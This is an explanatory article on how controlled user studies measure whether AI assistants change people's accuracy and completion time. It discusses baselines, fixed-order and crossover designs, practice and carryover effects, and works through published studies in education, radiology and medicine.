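# Controlled user studies of AI assistants: testing accuracy and completion time against unaided work

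## What is compared and what the comparison can show

A controlled user study of an AI assistant compares how well people do a task with and without the assistant, under conditions the researchers set. The assistant is usually a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The tasks range from looking up a rule in a handbook to debugging a database query or deciding whether a headache calls for an ambulance. Researchers look at whether people get more answers right, finish sooner and find the assistant useful.

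*Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Verşebeniuc, Elands and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 64 bachelor students at Maastricht University answered questions about the rules for their group projects in June 2024. Each student read eight short scenarios and picked an answer from a list that included "I don't know". In one scenario, a student called Luca plans his day carefully, but his bus leaves early and he misses the final project examination. Students had to say what happens to his grade. Thirty-four students answered the first four scenarios alone and the last four with a chatbot that looked up passages in the project documents. The other 30 used the chatbot for the first four and worked alone on the rest. On Luca's question, 32.4% of the students working alone chose the right answer, against 56.7% of those with the chatbot. On a later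 scenario, students with the chatbot did worse, with 35.3% choosing the right answer against 53.3% of those working alone.

### The effect of the assistant

For each of the 34 students who answered Luca's question alone, the effect of the chatbot is the difference between the answer the student gave and the answer the same student would have given at the same moment with the chatbot open. Nobody can observe both answers. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's result with the assistant and Y(0) for the result without it, on a given task at a given time, and define the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the effect is +1 when the chatbot turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 when it doesn't change whether the answer is right. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points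 out that this approach, called the potential outcomes framework, also underlies randomised trials in medicine and economics.

Giving the same person the same question twice does not solve the problem. Patel, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *A survey*, had 105 employees of a start-up find the answers to ten queries in the company's document system and then put the same queries to a chatbot. On simple queries, the sales staff averaged 690 seconds by hand and 130 seconds with the chatbot. Because they had already found the answers once, they might have taken longer with the chatbot had they used it first.

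A study can estimate the assistant's average effect over many people, usually by randomly assigning them to work with or without it. The aided and unaided groups then differ in ability and prior knowledge only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The average of Y in the unaided group therefore estimates what the aided group would have scored alone, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). When people choose for themselves, keen and skilled people tend to start using the assistant first, and their skill then looks like a benefit of the assistant.

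In a between-subjects study, each participant works either with or without the assistant. In a within-subject study, each participant does both, normally on different tasks, which largely removes differences between people from the comparison. However, something other than the assistant may change between the first part and the second. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used both kinds of comparison on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Some participants had to attempt each question alone before discussing it with a chatbot. Others went straight to the chatbot, and the researchers compared their answers with those of different people who had worked alone. Two answers from the same person give a more precise estimate. The researchers kept both versions because having already tried a question may change how someone uses the chatbot, and in ordinary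 life people probably go to it directly.

"The effect of the assistant" can also mean either the effect of having it or the effect of using it. Verşebeniuc and colleagues encouraged students to use the chatbot, but some may not have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends separate estimates of the effect of being assigned access, which includes people who ignored the tool, and the effect among people who used it. An employer deciding whether to buy licences mostly needs to know the effect of access.

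### Accuracy, completion time and perceived usefulness

Accuracy is the share of tasks that participants get right, judged against an answer key or by graders. Completion time runs from the start of a task to the final answer. Perceived usefulness is the participants' rating of how much the assistant helped them. Sometimes the assistant does better on every measure. In *Talk2X* (2025), people who looked up information with a chatbot took 790 seconds on average, while people who used the ordinary website took 1,233 seconds. The chatbot users were right 88% of the time, compared with 69% for the website users, and they gave the chatbot better usability ratings.

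Accuracy and completion time do not always improve together. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links between a document's text and figures. Readers who had the links wrote better answers but did not finish detectably sooner. They may have found the relevant details faster and used the time saved to double-check.

Ratings can diverge from accuracy even more sharply. On the Maastricht scenario where accuracy fell from 53.3% to 35.3%, nearly three quarters of the students with the chatbot rated its help 4 or 5 out of 5. The share answering "I don't know" dropped from 30% to 2.9%, so wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 62%. Verşebeniuc and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to information missing from the reference document, which left the chatbot unable to distinguish a project meeting from an exam. Many students apparently accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot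 and still rated it as helpful.

### Why a benchmark score does not answer the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers put directly to a model. It is much cheaper than a user study, but a model with a high score may not help people as much as the score suggests.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether LLMs help people assess medical scenarios, with 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. When given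 the full scenarios without a human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, so many participants were shown a relevant condition but left it out of their answer. The models' scores on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios were largely uncorrelated with participants' performance.

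Chang and colleagues found a milder version of the same gap. When the models were tested without users, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. Its lead shrank to 9 points when participants went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question first. Users left out context that the benchmark supplies in full, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

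The models in both studies date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy in conversation, for instance by prompting the user for the missing symptom. Even with a better model, however, a benchmark cannot measure how much the assistant helps, because it includes no results from people working unaided.

### What counts as working manually

A manual baseline is people's performance on the same kind of task without the AI assistant, under stated rules about which other tools they may use. Hardly anyone works without tools, so the result depends on those rules. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any measured benefit is "always relative to something".

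*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) compared web search alone with web search plus an LLM. Participants repairing database queries completed 5 of 16 tasks with search alone and 32 of 43 with both. This is evidence of what an LLM adds to search, but not of how much it would help a programmer with no internet connection. In *Comparing the Utility, Preference, and Performance of Course Material Search Functionality* (2024), students looked for course information with a search bar or a chatbot. They rated the chatbot only slightly more useful than the search bar, which is a stronger baseline than lecture notes alone.

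The Maastricht study should describe its unaided condition more clearly. Verşebeniuc and colleagues write that students "could not use the VA" (virtual assistant), which leaves open whether students could consult the rules themselves. If they answered from memory, some of the chatbot's advantage came from access to the rules, which a PDF would also have provided. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating results that includes a "compared with" field, and a finding is not fully described without it. Specifying the comparison has become harder because everyday software often has AI built in, so keeping AI out of the unaided condition takes explicit rules.

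The term "baseline" is not used consistently. Paskov and colleagues call the comparison group inside a study the control condition and keep "baseline" for a reference point that allows comparison across studies or over time. A "human baseline" is people's score on a test, used as a yardstick for a model's score, whereas a manual baseline is the performance of people working without an assistant, used as a yardstick for people working with one. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found them too loosely designed and documented to support firm claims that a model outperforms people.

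### The term "human uplift study"

In AI policy, this kind of research is commonly called a "human uplift study". Paskov and colleagues define it as a study that uses a randomised trial or a similar method to measure how much access to an AI system, or use of it, changes people's performance on a task. They also call the name a misnomer, because not all such studies find that performance improves. Medicine and economics usually use the term "treatment effect", which, unlike "uplift", can refer to a benefit, a harm or no effect.

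The medical study by Bean and colleagues is an uplift study that found no uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is less clear-cut. Participants with an LLM got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, but access to the LLM did not consistently raise the share who finished the tasks. Whether that counts as uplift depends on whether partial progress matters to the person asking, as it may well in work on biological risk.

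Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at the think tank RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute relates it to what bad actors could do with AI. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has applied it to a change in performance between versions of a model, with no human participants.

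### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists sort the ways in which a study can mislead under four headings, and the Maastricht study supplies an example for each.

Construct validity is how well a study's tasks, conditions and measures match what it claims to study. The chatbot tested by Verşebeniuc and colleagues was meant to answer students who ask in their own words. If students paste in the whole scenario, the test is closer to a benchmark. The researchers noticed that participants were not phrasing their own questions, so they disabled copying and pasting after the second day of testing.

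Internal validity is the extent to which the assistant, and not something else, caused the difference in results. Averaging the published percentages of correct answers over each block of four scenarios gives this:

| Group | First four scenarios | Last four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 34 students | 21% alone | 48% with the chatbot |
| 30 students | 39% with the chatbot | 51% alone |

Both groups did better in the second half, whether or not they had the chatbot for it. The later scenarios may have been easier, or students may have become used to the task. If only the first group had taken part, the chatbot would seem to have more than doubled accuracy; across both groups, its average advantage is about 7 percentage points. In *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), all ten participants followed the same order, reading raw result files first and a dashboard second. The paper accordingly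 reports a difference in reading performance and does not claim to have isolated the dashboard's effect.

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of the assistant. The Maastricht figures come from students in one department, with one set of project rules and a mid-2024 chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how an office worker would perform with a newer model and a longer manual.

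Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which a study has enough data, and sound enough analysis, to support the claimed effect and its size. Each percentage is based on 30 or 34 students, so one changed answer moves it by about three points. Verşebeniuc and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement, but only after excluding two of the three scenarios in which accuracy fell. They excluded one because it depended on the gap in the reference document, and the other because it described a situation that the rules did not cover. However, these reasons emerged from the testing itself, and students with a real problem would still have asked the chatbot such questions.

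## Studies in which everyone works unaided first

In a fixed-order study, the simplest form of within-subject study, everyone works unaided first and with the assistant second. The Maastricht study was not fixed-order, because 30 students used the chatbot first while the rest started unaided.

### How a session runs

The researchers first explain the task, often with a worked example, and say which tools participants may use. Participants then complete one set of tasks without the assistant while the researchers record their answers and times. The researchers introduce the assistant only after this first set, showing what it can do and perhaps letting participants try it on an item that does not count. Participants then complete a second set, which should be as difficult as the first, with the assistant available. Finally, they fill in a questionnaire about how useful, trustworthy and easy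 to use they found the assistant.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, used this procedure to study intrusion detection, the task of deciding from network traffic records whether someone is attacking a computer system. The 24 participants knew computer science, but none had hands-on experience of the task. Each judged two samples of traffic alone and then two new ones with an assistant built on GPT-4. The share of intrusions they caught rose from 59% alone to 75% with the assistant. Their F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.649 to 0.766.

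Researchers choose this order for several reasons. The unaided score cannot be affected by the assistant, because participants have not used it yet. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries, everyone read static text before using an interactive LLM. The researchers reasoned that skills picked up from the LLM might raise later scores on static text, whereas reading static text was less likely to help people with the LLM. A fixed order also gives everyone the tool, which makes it easier to recruit employees or students who would resent missing out. Since each person supplies both scores, one small group is enough, so a teacher can run such a study with ten willing students, who would be hard to split into two useful groups.

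Tariq and colleagues said they also put unaided work first because the task was demanding, and they did not want a high mental load to tire participants and confuse the results. This reason is less convincing, because someone who judges four samples does the same amount of work in either order, and a fixed order makes any tiredness fall on the assisted half every time.

### What the difference between the two scores contains

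Write m(c, p, s) for the participants' average result, whether accuracy or time. Here c is the condition (0 without the assistant, 1 with it), p is the part of the study (1 or 2), and s is the task set (A or B). A fixed-order study measures m(0, 1, A) and m(1, 2, B). The difference between them splits into three terms:

m(1, 2, B) − m(0, 1, A)
= [m(1, 2, B) − m(0, 2, B)]
+ [m(0, 2, B) − m(0, 1, B)]
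+ [m(0, 1, B) − m(0, 1, A)]

The inner quantities cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. The first bracket is the effect of the assistant: the same people, on the same tasks at the same time, with and without it. The second is the period effect, a change between the first and second part that would occur without any assistant. The third is the difference in difficulty between the task sets. In words:

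observed change = effect of the assistant + period effect + difference between task sets

Nobody in the study does set B unaided, so the researchers can estimate the sum but not its individual parts. Recruiting more participants would make that estimate more precise, but it would not help them separate the parts.

### A worked example

Suppose office workers take an average of 20 minutes on a first set of tasks, working alone, and 14 minutes on a second set, working with an assistant. Similar people who work unaided throughout take 20 minutes on the first set and 17 on the second. If the two sets are equally hard, practice accounts for 3 of the 6 minutes saved and the assistant for the other 3. The time ratio, which is typical time with the assistant divided by typical time without it, is 14/17, or 0.82, a saving of 18%. Dividing by the first unaided time instead gives 14/20, or 0.70, which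 overstates the saving as 30%.

The 17 minutes came from people outside the fixed-order study. Without them, the fall from 20 to 14 is compatible with very different assistants:

| Time on the second set without the assistant | Period effect | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 2 minutes slower | 8 minutes saved |
| 20 minutes | none | 6 minutes saved |
| 17 minutes | 3 minutes faster | 3 minutes saved |
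| 14 minutes | 6 minutes faster | none |
| 12 minutes | 8 minutes faster | 2 minutes lost |

Comparing unaided work in a first round with aided work in a second can greatly overstate the time an assistant saves. In *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, experienced readers looked for the spread of cancer on scans in two rounds, each with and without machine-learning software. Unaided readings in the first round took 715 seconds on average, and readings with the software in the second took 453, so a fixed-order study would have reported a saving of 262 seconds. But unaided readings in the second round averaged 481 seconds, only 28 more than readings with the software. Medians give a fairer picture because a few very slow readings inflated the first-round average. The median was 600 seconds unaided in the first round, then 420 unaided and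 390 with the software in the second. By this measure, the fixed-order saving would be 210 seconds, but unaided readings also became 180 seconds faster between rounds.

On an unfamiliar task, practice can matter even more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked people to arrange six objects to satisfy five logical constraints. Seventy-five participants never used AI, either because they had no access to it or because they chose not to. Between the first phase and the last, they went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute, an increase of 90%. A useless assistant introduced just before the last phase would have appeared to almost double their speed. This gain is probably near the top of the range for practice effects, because participants saw the correct solution after every puzzle and could learn to use hidden visual cues.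 Employees who have looked things up in the same handbook for years have much less left to learn.

### Which way the errors run

Practice makes people faster and usually more accurate, so it exaggerates the benefit of an assistant that comes second. This includes practice with the study itself, such as learning where the answer button is or how much detail an answer needs. Fatigue makes people slower and less accurate, so the assistant looks worse than it is. Boredom can lead people to rush through the last few tasks, which makes the assistant look faster but less accurate than it is.

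Regression to the mean can distort results when researchers select or group people by their unaided scores. A person's score on one test is partly luck, so people who do unusually badly the first time tend to do better the second time without any help. If researchers offer the assistant only to people with low unaided scores, or report the gains of the weakest third separately, they count this improvement as a benefit of the assistant. Selecting people with high scores makes the assistant look less helpful than it is. Regression to the mean should not shift the average of a group that wasn't selected by score.

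The second experiment by Tariq and colleagues gave evidence of a period effect. Thirty-four people each judged whether six emails were phishing, three alone and three with an assistant, and the researchers randomized which came first. Performance rose over the six emails in both orders. Tariq and colleagues suggested that the assistant had taught people something, but those who started alone would also have improved with practice. At each position in the sequence, people with the assistant still did better than people without it, which is good evidence that it helped with detecting phishing. The intrusion experiment does not allow this comparison, so its rise in F1 from 0.649 to 0.766 may partly reflect practice. Each half had only two samples, so one unusually hard sample in the first half could also have contributed.

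### The B-Method study

The order can also make an assistant look useless or harmful. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) studied undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg who were learning the B-Method, a mathematical notation for stating exactly what a piece of software must do. The students wrote two specifications from plain-English descriptions of software, with up to 120 minutes for each. For the first they had the usual editing tool, class notes, examples and reference documents, and for the second they also had ChatGPT. Two instructors marked the specifications for correctness.

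| Year | Students | First specification, without ChatGPT | Second specification, with ChatGPT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 77.92% | 59.78% | −18.14 |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.33% | 70.88% | −2.45 |

Capozucca and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT did not help the students write better specifications. They kept the room, the equipment, the time limit and the difficulty of the requirements the same, but acknowledged that it is difficult to attribute a change to ChatGPT without a control group, and that with so few students they could have missed a small benefit.

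However, the first specification counted for 30% of the course mark, while the second was part of a voluntary study that offered no incentive, so students had more reason to try hard on the first. ChatGPT helped them in both years if they would have scored 50% on the second specification without it, but hurt them in both if practice would have raised their unaided score to 80%. The scores don't show which is closer to the truth, so the claim that ChatGPT "did not help" goes beyond the evidence, as "made them worse" would.

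Recruitment may also have affected the scores. The researchers invited students to take part on the day they received feedback on the first specification. In 2024, ten of the 19 students on the course joined. If a good mark made students more willing to volunteer, regression to the mean would have lowered their second score. This effect is unlikely to explain the larger fall in 2023, when six of the seven students took part. But in a group of six, one student who drops from 100% to 35% lowers the average by almost 11 points.

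The researchers also asked students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could while putting correctness first, so some may have relied on it more than they would have by choice. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-4 in 2024, and Capozucca and colleagues suggest that a better model, more skilful use or both may explain the smaller fall in the second year. Different students took part each year, which could also explain it. The paper reports no completion times, so it is unclear whether the 2024 students saved enough time to make up for a slightly lower mark.

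### Partial remedies

Researchers can remove one of the three terms, the difference in difficulty between the task sets, by rotating the sets. Half of the participants do set A alone and then set B with the assistant, and the other half do B alone and then A with the assistant. If B is harder than A, it lowers the assisted scores of one half and the unaided scores of the other by the same amount, so the difference cancels in the average. The period effect remains, because everyone still uses the assistant second.

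*Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025) describes a study in which 164 people answered general knowledge questions in four sessions, alternating between working without search tools and with them. The researchers reversed the order of the questions for one of two groups and described this as counterbalancing to minimise order effects. This balanced the order of the questions, but every participant still began without search tools and finished with them.

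In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), participants judged four health claims with AI and then four without it. Accuracy was 88.6% with AI and 69.2% without it in one group, and 92.1% and 64.3% in another. The researchers shuffled the claims, but they acknowledged that these gaps do not isolate the effect of AI because the assisted trials still came first. In that order, fatigue would widen the gap and practice would narrow it.

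Another remedy is to let people practise until their performance levels off, then take the baseline. The MRI readings give some idea of how long this might take. Without the software, experienced readers averaged 715 seconds in the first round, 481 in the second and 454 in a smaller third round, so one practice round would have removed most of the period effect. Inexperienced readers averaged 842, 544 and 351 seconds, so they may still have been getting faster at the end, although the last figure comes from only seven readings. Practice also lengthens the session, which causes fatigue and boredom. And it changes the result, because the study then measures how much the assistant helps people who have just rehearsed the task and may need it less than newcomers do.

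Researchers can also have participants work unaided again at the end. If unaided performance would change by the same amount from each block to the next, the average of the first and last blocks equals what it would have been in the middle one. Suppose the office workers take 20 minutes alone, 14 with the assistant and 14 alone again. Their unaided times average 17 minutes, so the assistant saves 3. But people usually learn most at the start. If their unaided times would have been 20, 17 and 16 minutes, the first and last average 18, and the estimated saving is 4 minutes, a third too high. The method also assumes that using the assistant does not affect later unaided work. Wu and colleagues found that participants who had asked for AI help did worse in the last phase than those who had not.

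In *ReLay*, the researchers checked for practice effects within each condition. They found no significant change from one text to the next while participants used the LLM and no steady trend while they read static text, but a rise of 0.70 at the switch between the two. Gradual practice does not normally produce a sudden jump, so this check makes the study more convincing. However, the texts also changed at the switch, and participants may have paid more attention because the tool was new. The researchers acknowledged that they could not completely rule out practice or fatigue.

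### Answering the same item twice

In a different format, participants answer an item alone, see the AI's advice on it and answer again before moving on. Both answers are to the same item, so differences between task sets don't affect the comparison. Researchers can also see exactly when advice turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

Valbjörnsson (2024), in *Trust and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Visual Problem Solving*, gave 25 people 12 puzzles in which they had to find the missing figure in a pattern. The advice was deliberately wrong half of the time, but participants still improved from an average of 8.68 correct answers to 9.6. Weaker participants gained most, but regression to the mean may have contributed, because Valbjörnsson used the first answers both to measure skill and as the starting point for the gain. The best participants also had almost no room to improve.

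In this format, the period effect is what people gain from a second look at a question, when they may notice a slip or think of another approach even without advice. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, measured this effect with a longer gap between the two answers. Master's students at a German university took a whole multiple-choice test twice, and the researchers encouraged them to take an hour's break in between. One group worked unaided both times, while another saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations on the second attempt only.

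| Course | Unaided both times | Unaided, then with GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 79.3% to 80.7% (15 students) | 80.9% to 85.5% (11 students) |
| Computer vision | 91.4% to 91.8% (16 students) | 94.8% to 93.8% (9 students) |

A second attempt alone raised scores by about one point or less, far from the 90% improvement on the logic puzzles. These students did not learn the right answers between attempts, and most of those in the unaided data analysis group got exactly the same score twice. Subtracting the change in the unaided groups leaves a gain of about 3 points from GPT-4o in data analysis and a loss of just over 1 point in computer vision. This pattern makes sense, because GPT-4o scored higher than the students on the data analysis test, with 90%, and lower than them on the computer vision test, with 84%. But the groups were small, as Stamatakis and colleagues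 conceded, and neither difference was statistically significant in their main analysis.

When participants work unaided first, the study measures how advice affects people who have already formed an opinion. They may defend a wrong answer, or they may spot a mistake in the advice that someone new to the question would miss.

### Sequential reading in radiology

Radiologists have used the same-item format for many years to test software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. In this format, which they call sequential reading, the radiologist interprets the scan unaided and then immediately sees the software's marks. The main alternative is a crossover study, in which each radiologist reads the same scans in two sessions, one with the software and one without.

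In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration advises manufacturers to choose the study format that matches how doctors will use the product. It recommends sequential reading for software that doctors consult only after their own interpretation. For software that is available throughout the reading, it recommends a crossover study, with at least four weeks between sessions so that doctors forget the scans. By that reasoning, the sequential format suits an assistant that checks finished work but not a chatbot, which most people use from the start.

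The FDA describes two ways in which sequential reading can exaggerate the software's benefit. The radiologist spends extra time on each scan, which may improve the result without any help from the software. The radiologist may also "undercall" the first reading, reporting fewer abnormalities than usual because a second chance is coming. To discourage undercalling, the FDA suggests leaving a random share of the scans without a second reading and telling the radiologist which ones only after the first, so that any first reading could be the last. This method doesn't correct for the extra time, but it would also discourage low effort in a chatbot study, where participants may not think hard about a question if they know they will get help.

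*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) examines how much the choice of format matters, using two studies that had collected unaided readings in both formats. In the larger study, 19 readers searched scans of 100 patients for polyps in the colon. Their sensitivity, the share of patients with polyps whom they identified, was 46.6% unaided in the crossover format, 48.7% unaided in the sequential format and 52.1% with the software. The software's estimated benefit was therefore 5.5 percentage points in the crossover format and 3.4 in the sequential format.

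The unaided score was slightly higher in the sequential format, whereas undercalling would have lowered it. Perhaps readers look harder when they know a computer will check their work. Obuchowski and colleagues concluded that the estimated effect is similar in both formats and that sequential reading can save time and money. That is fair for most of their measures, on which the formats differed by a point or two, but the sequential estimate of the effect on sensitivity was more than a third smaller.

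Sequential reading gave much more precise results, with a standard error of 0.9 points for the change in sensitivity, compared with 1.9 in the crossover format. The difference between two scores varies less when the scores are more closely correlated. The correlation between unaided and aided scores was 0.94 in the sequential format and 0.71 in the crossover format, because a radiologist who reads a scan twice within minutes mostly repeats the first judgement.

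### Why time is hard to interpret when people see an item twice

A radiologist who spends 60 seconds on a scan alone and another 20 with the software's marks has spent 80 seconds in total. The total can't fall below 60 seconds however good the software is, so this comparison cannot show that the software saves time. Counting only the last 20 seconds is also misleading, because the radiologist has already studied the scan.

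In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, five readers interpreted the same chest X-rays twice without aid. The second reading took between 10% and 46% less time than the first. If the readers had used an ineffective assistant for the second reading, it would have appeared to save all of that time. The sales staff studied by Patel and colleagues had already found the answers by hand, so familiarity may also explain part of the 81% fall in their search times on simple queries.

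How long people take over the second answer also depends on whether the advice matches their first. In the puzzle study, Valbjörnsson found that participants averaged 15.2 seconds when the AI agreed with their first answer and 28.4 seconds when it did not. A more accurate assistant could therefore slow people down by disagreeing more often with those who are wrong.

In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray without software and then again with it in the same session, and the researchers recorded reading times by hand. They acknowledged that they had not statistically controlled for repeated exposure or reading order, so any difference between the two times combines the effect of the software with the effect of having already read the X-ray.

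Total time shows how much longer the work takes if people consult the assistant after finishing it themselves. To find out whether the assistant saves time when people have it from the start, researchers need to give them items they have not yet attempted. Completion times can differ substantially between the two arrangements. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which radiologists finished sooner when they had the software's marks from the start than when they saw them only after their own reading.

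## Studies that vary the order of the two conditions

In a crossover study, one randomly chosen group works unaided first and then with the assistant, and the other group does the reverse. The Maastricht study used this design. Practice favours whichever condition comes second, so researchers can remove its effect by combining the two groups' results. This does not remove every effect of order, however, because using an assistant may change how people later work without it.

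### What cancels and what does not

Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, define carryover as the effect of one treatment persisting when people move on to another. Write μ for the average unaided result in the first part, τ for the effect of the assistant and π for the period effect. Let λM be the carryover from manual work into later work with the assistant, and λA the carryover from AI work into later manual work. If the task sets are equally hard, the averages are:

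| Group | First part | Second part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual first | μ | μ + π + τ + λM | π + τ + λM |
| AI first | μ + τ | μ + π + λA | π − τ + λA |

Random assignment gives both groups the same μ, apart from chance. Researchers subtract one change from the other and halve the result:

½[(π + τ + λM) − (π − τ + λA)] = τ + (λM − λA)/2

The period effect drops out because both changes contain it. Carryover drops out only if it is the same in both directions.

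Suppose office workers take 20 minutes to do a first set of tasks by hand. Practice would save them 3 minutes on the second set (π = −3), and the assistant saves 4 minutes (τ = −4). Manual work has no carryover (λM = 0).

| Carryover from AI work (λA) | Manual first | AI first | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, then 13 minutes | 16, then 17 minutes | 4 minutes saved |
| 2 minutes slower | 20, then 13 minutes | 16, then 19 minutes | 5 minutes saved |
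| 2 minutes faster | 20, then 13 minutes | 16, then 15 minutes | 3 minutes saved |

In the middle row, people who used the assistant first take 2 minutes longer by hand than they would have after a first round of manual work, perhaps because they missed the practice. The estimate is −4 + (0 − 2)/2 = −5, which overstates the benefit. In the last row, they learn a quicker method from the assistant and keep using it when they work by hand, so the estimate of −3 understates the benefit.

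A fixed-order study would have only the manual-first group and would report a saving of 7 minutes, which is a larger error than either of these. When λM is zero, the fixed-order error is π and the crossover error is half of λA, so the crossover study is closer to the truth unless the carryover is more than twice the size of the period effect.

In drug trials, carryover is often one-sided. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a drug and a placebo. Patients who start with the placebo are unlikely to carry anything over, but the drug may still be working when patients who started with it switch to the placebo, which makes the placebo look effective. *ReLay* gives similar reasoning for showing everyone the static text before the LLM. This order avoided carryover from the LLM (λA) but left the period effect (π) in the result.

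Someone who has spent twenty minutes searching a handbook may ask a chatbot better questions afterwards and notice more of its mistakes, so λM, the carryover effect of working by hand, may not be zero either.

### How AI use affects later unaided work

Experiments have found carryover from AI work in both directions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 people in the United States to solve 15 fraction problems online. They randomly assigned 191 to have GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other 163 did all 15 problems alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip problems without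 penalty.

On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Both groups were now working unaided, as the control group had throughout, so the difference in solve rates, −17 percentage points, is a direct estimate of λA.

However, that figure is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could still solve three by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) but 43 of the 163 in the control group (26%), so the control group lost weak participants while similar people stayed in the AI group.

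Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem themselves and ran a second experiment with 667 people to fix it. Everyone first tried three easy problems by hand, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them or failed an attention check. This time they excluded 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap, 76% against 89%.

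In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints or clarification. The two subgroups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

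By contrast, training with AI annotations improved later unaided accuracy among medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 of them to tell benign from malignant lung nodules on CT scans. After a lecture, the trainees went through ten cases in a 25-minute workshop, where a randomly chosen half saw AI annotations showing each nodule's outline, its probability of being malignant and seven measurements. Half of each group then judged 30 new scans without AI. Those who had trained with the annotations got 71.0% right, and the others 67.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 6.3 points, so the benefit could be very small.

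Their second study, with 240 other trainees, is closer to a crossover. One group had AI for the first 15 scans, then worked without it on the last 15, getting 87.7% of those right. Trainees who had worked alone throughout got 77.8% right on the same scans, so λA is +9.9 points.

He and colleagues suggest that people learn from AI when they can still see the case themselves and have a reason to study it. Their trainees could see each scan and had to make the final diagnosis, knowing that the AI could be wrong. It was wrong on 5 of the 30 scans. The top 3% of trainees also won a cash prize. The people doing fractions got the same pay whatever they answered, and could copy a reply without reading the problem. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments also differ in participants, tasks and type of AI, and nobody varied these one at a time.

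If λM is zero, a λA of −6 points makes a crossover study overstate the gain in accuracy by 3 points. In the first study by He and colleagues, AI raised accuracy by 7.7 points while trainees were using it. With a λA of +9.9 points and λM still zero, a crossover study would report that gain as less than 3 points, and a small study might well fail to detect it.

### Why a break does not erase learning

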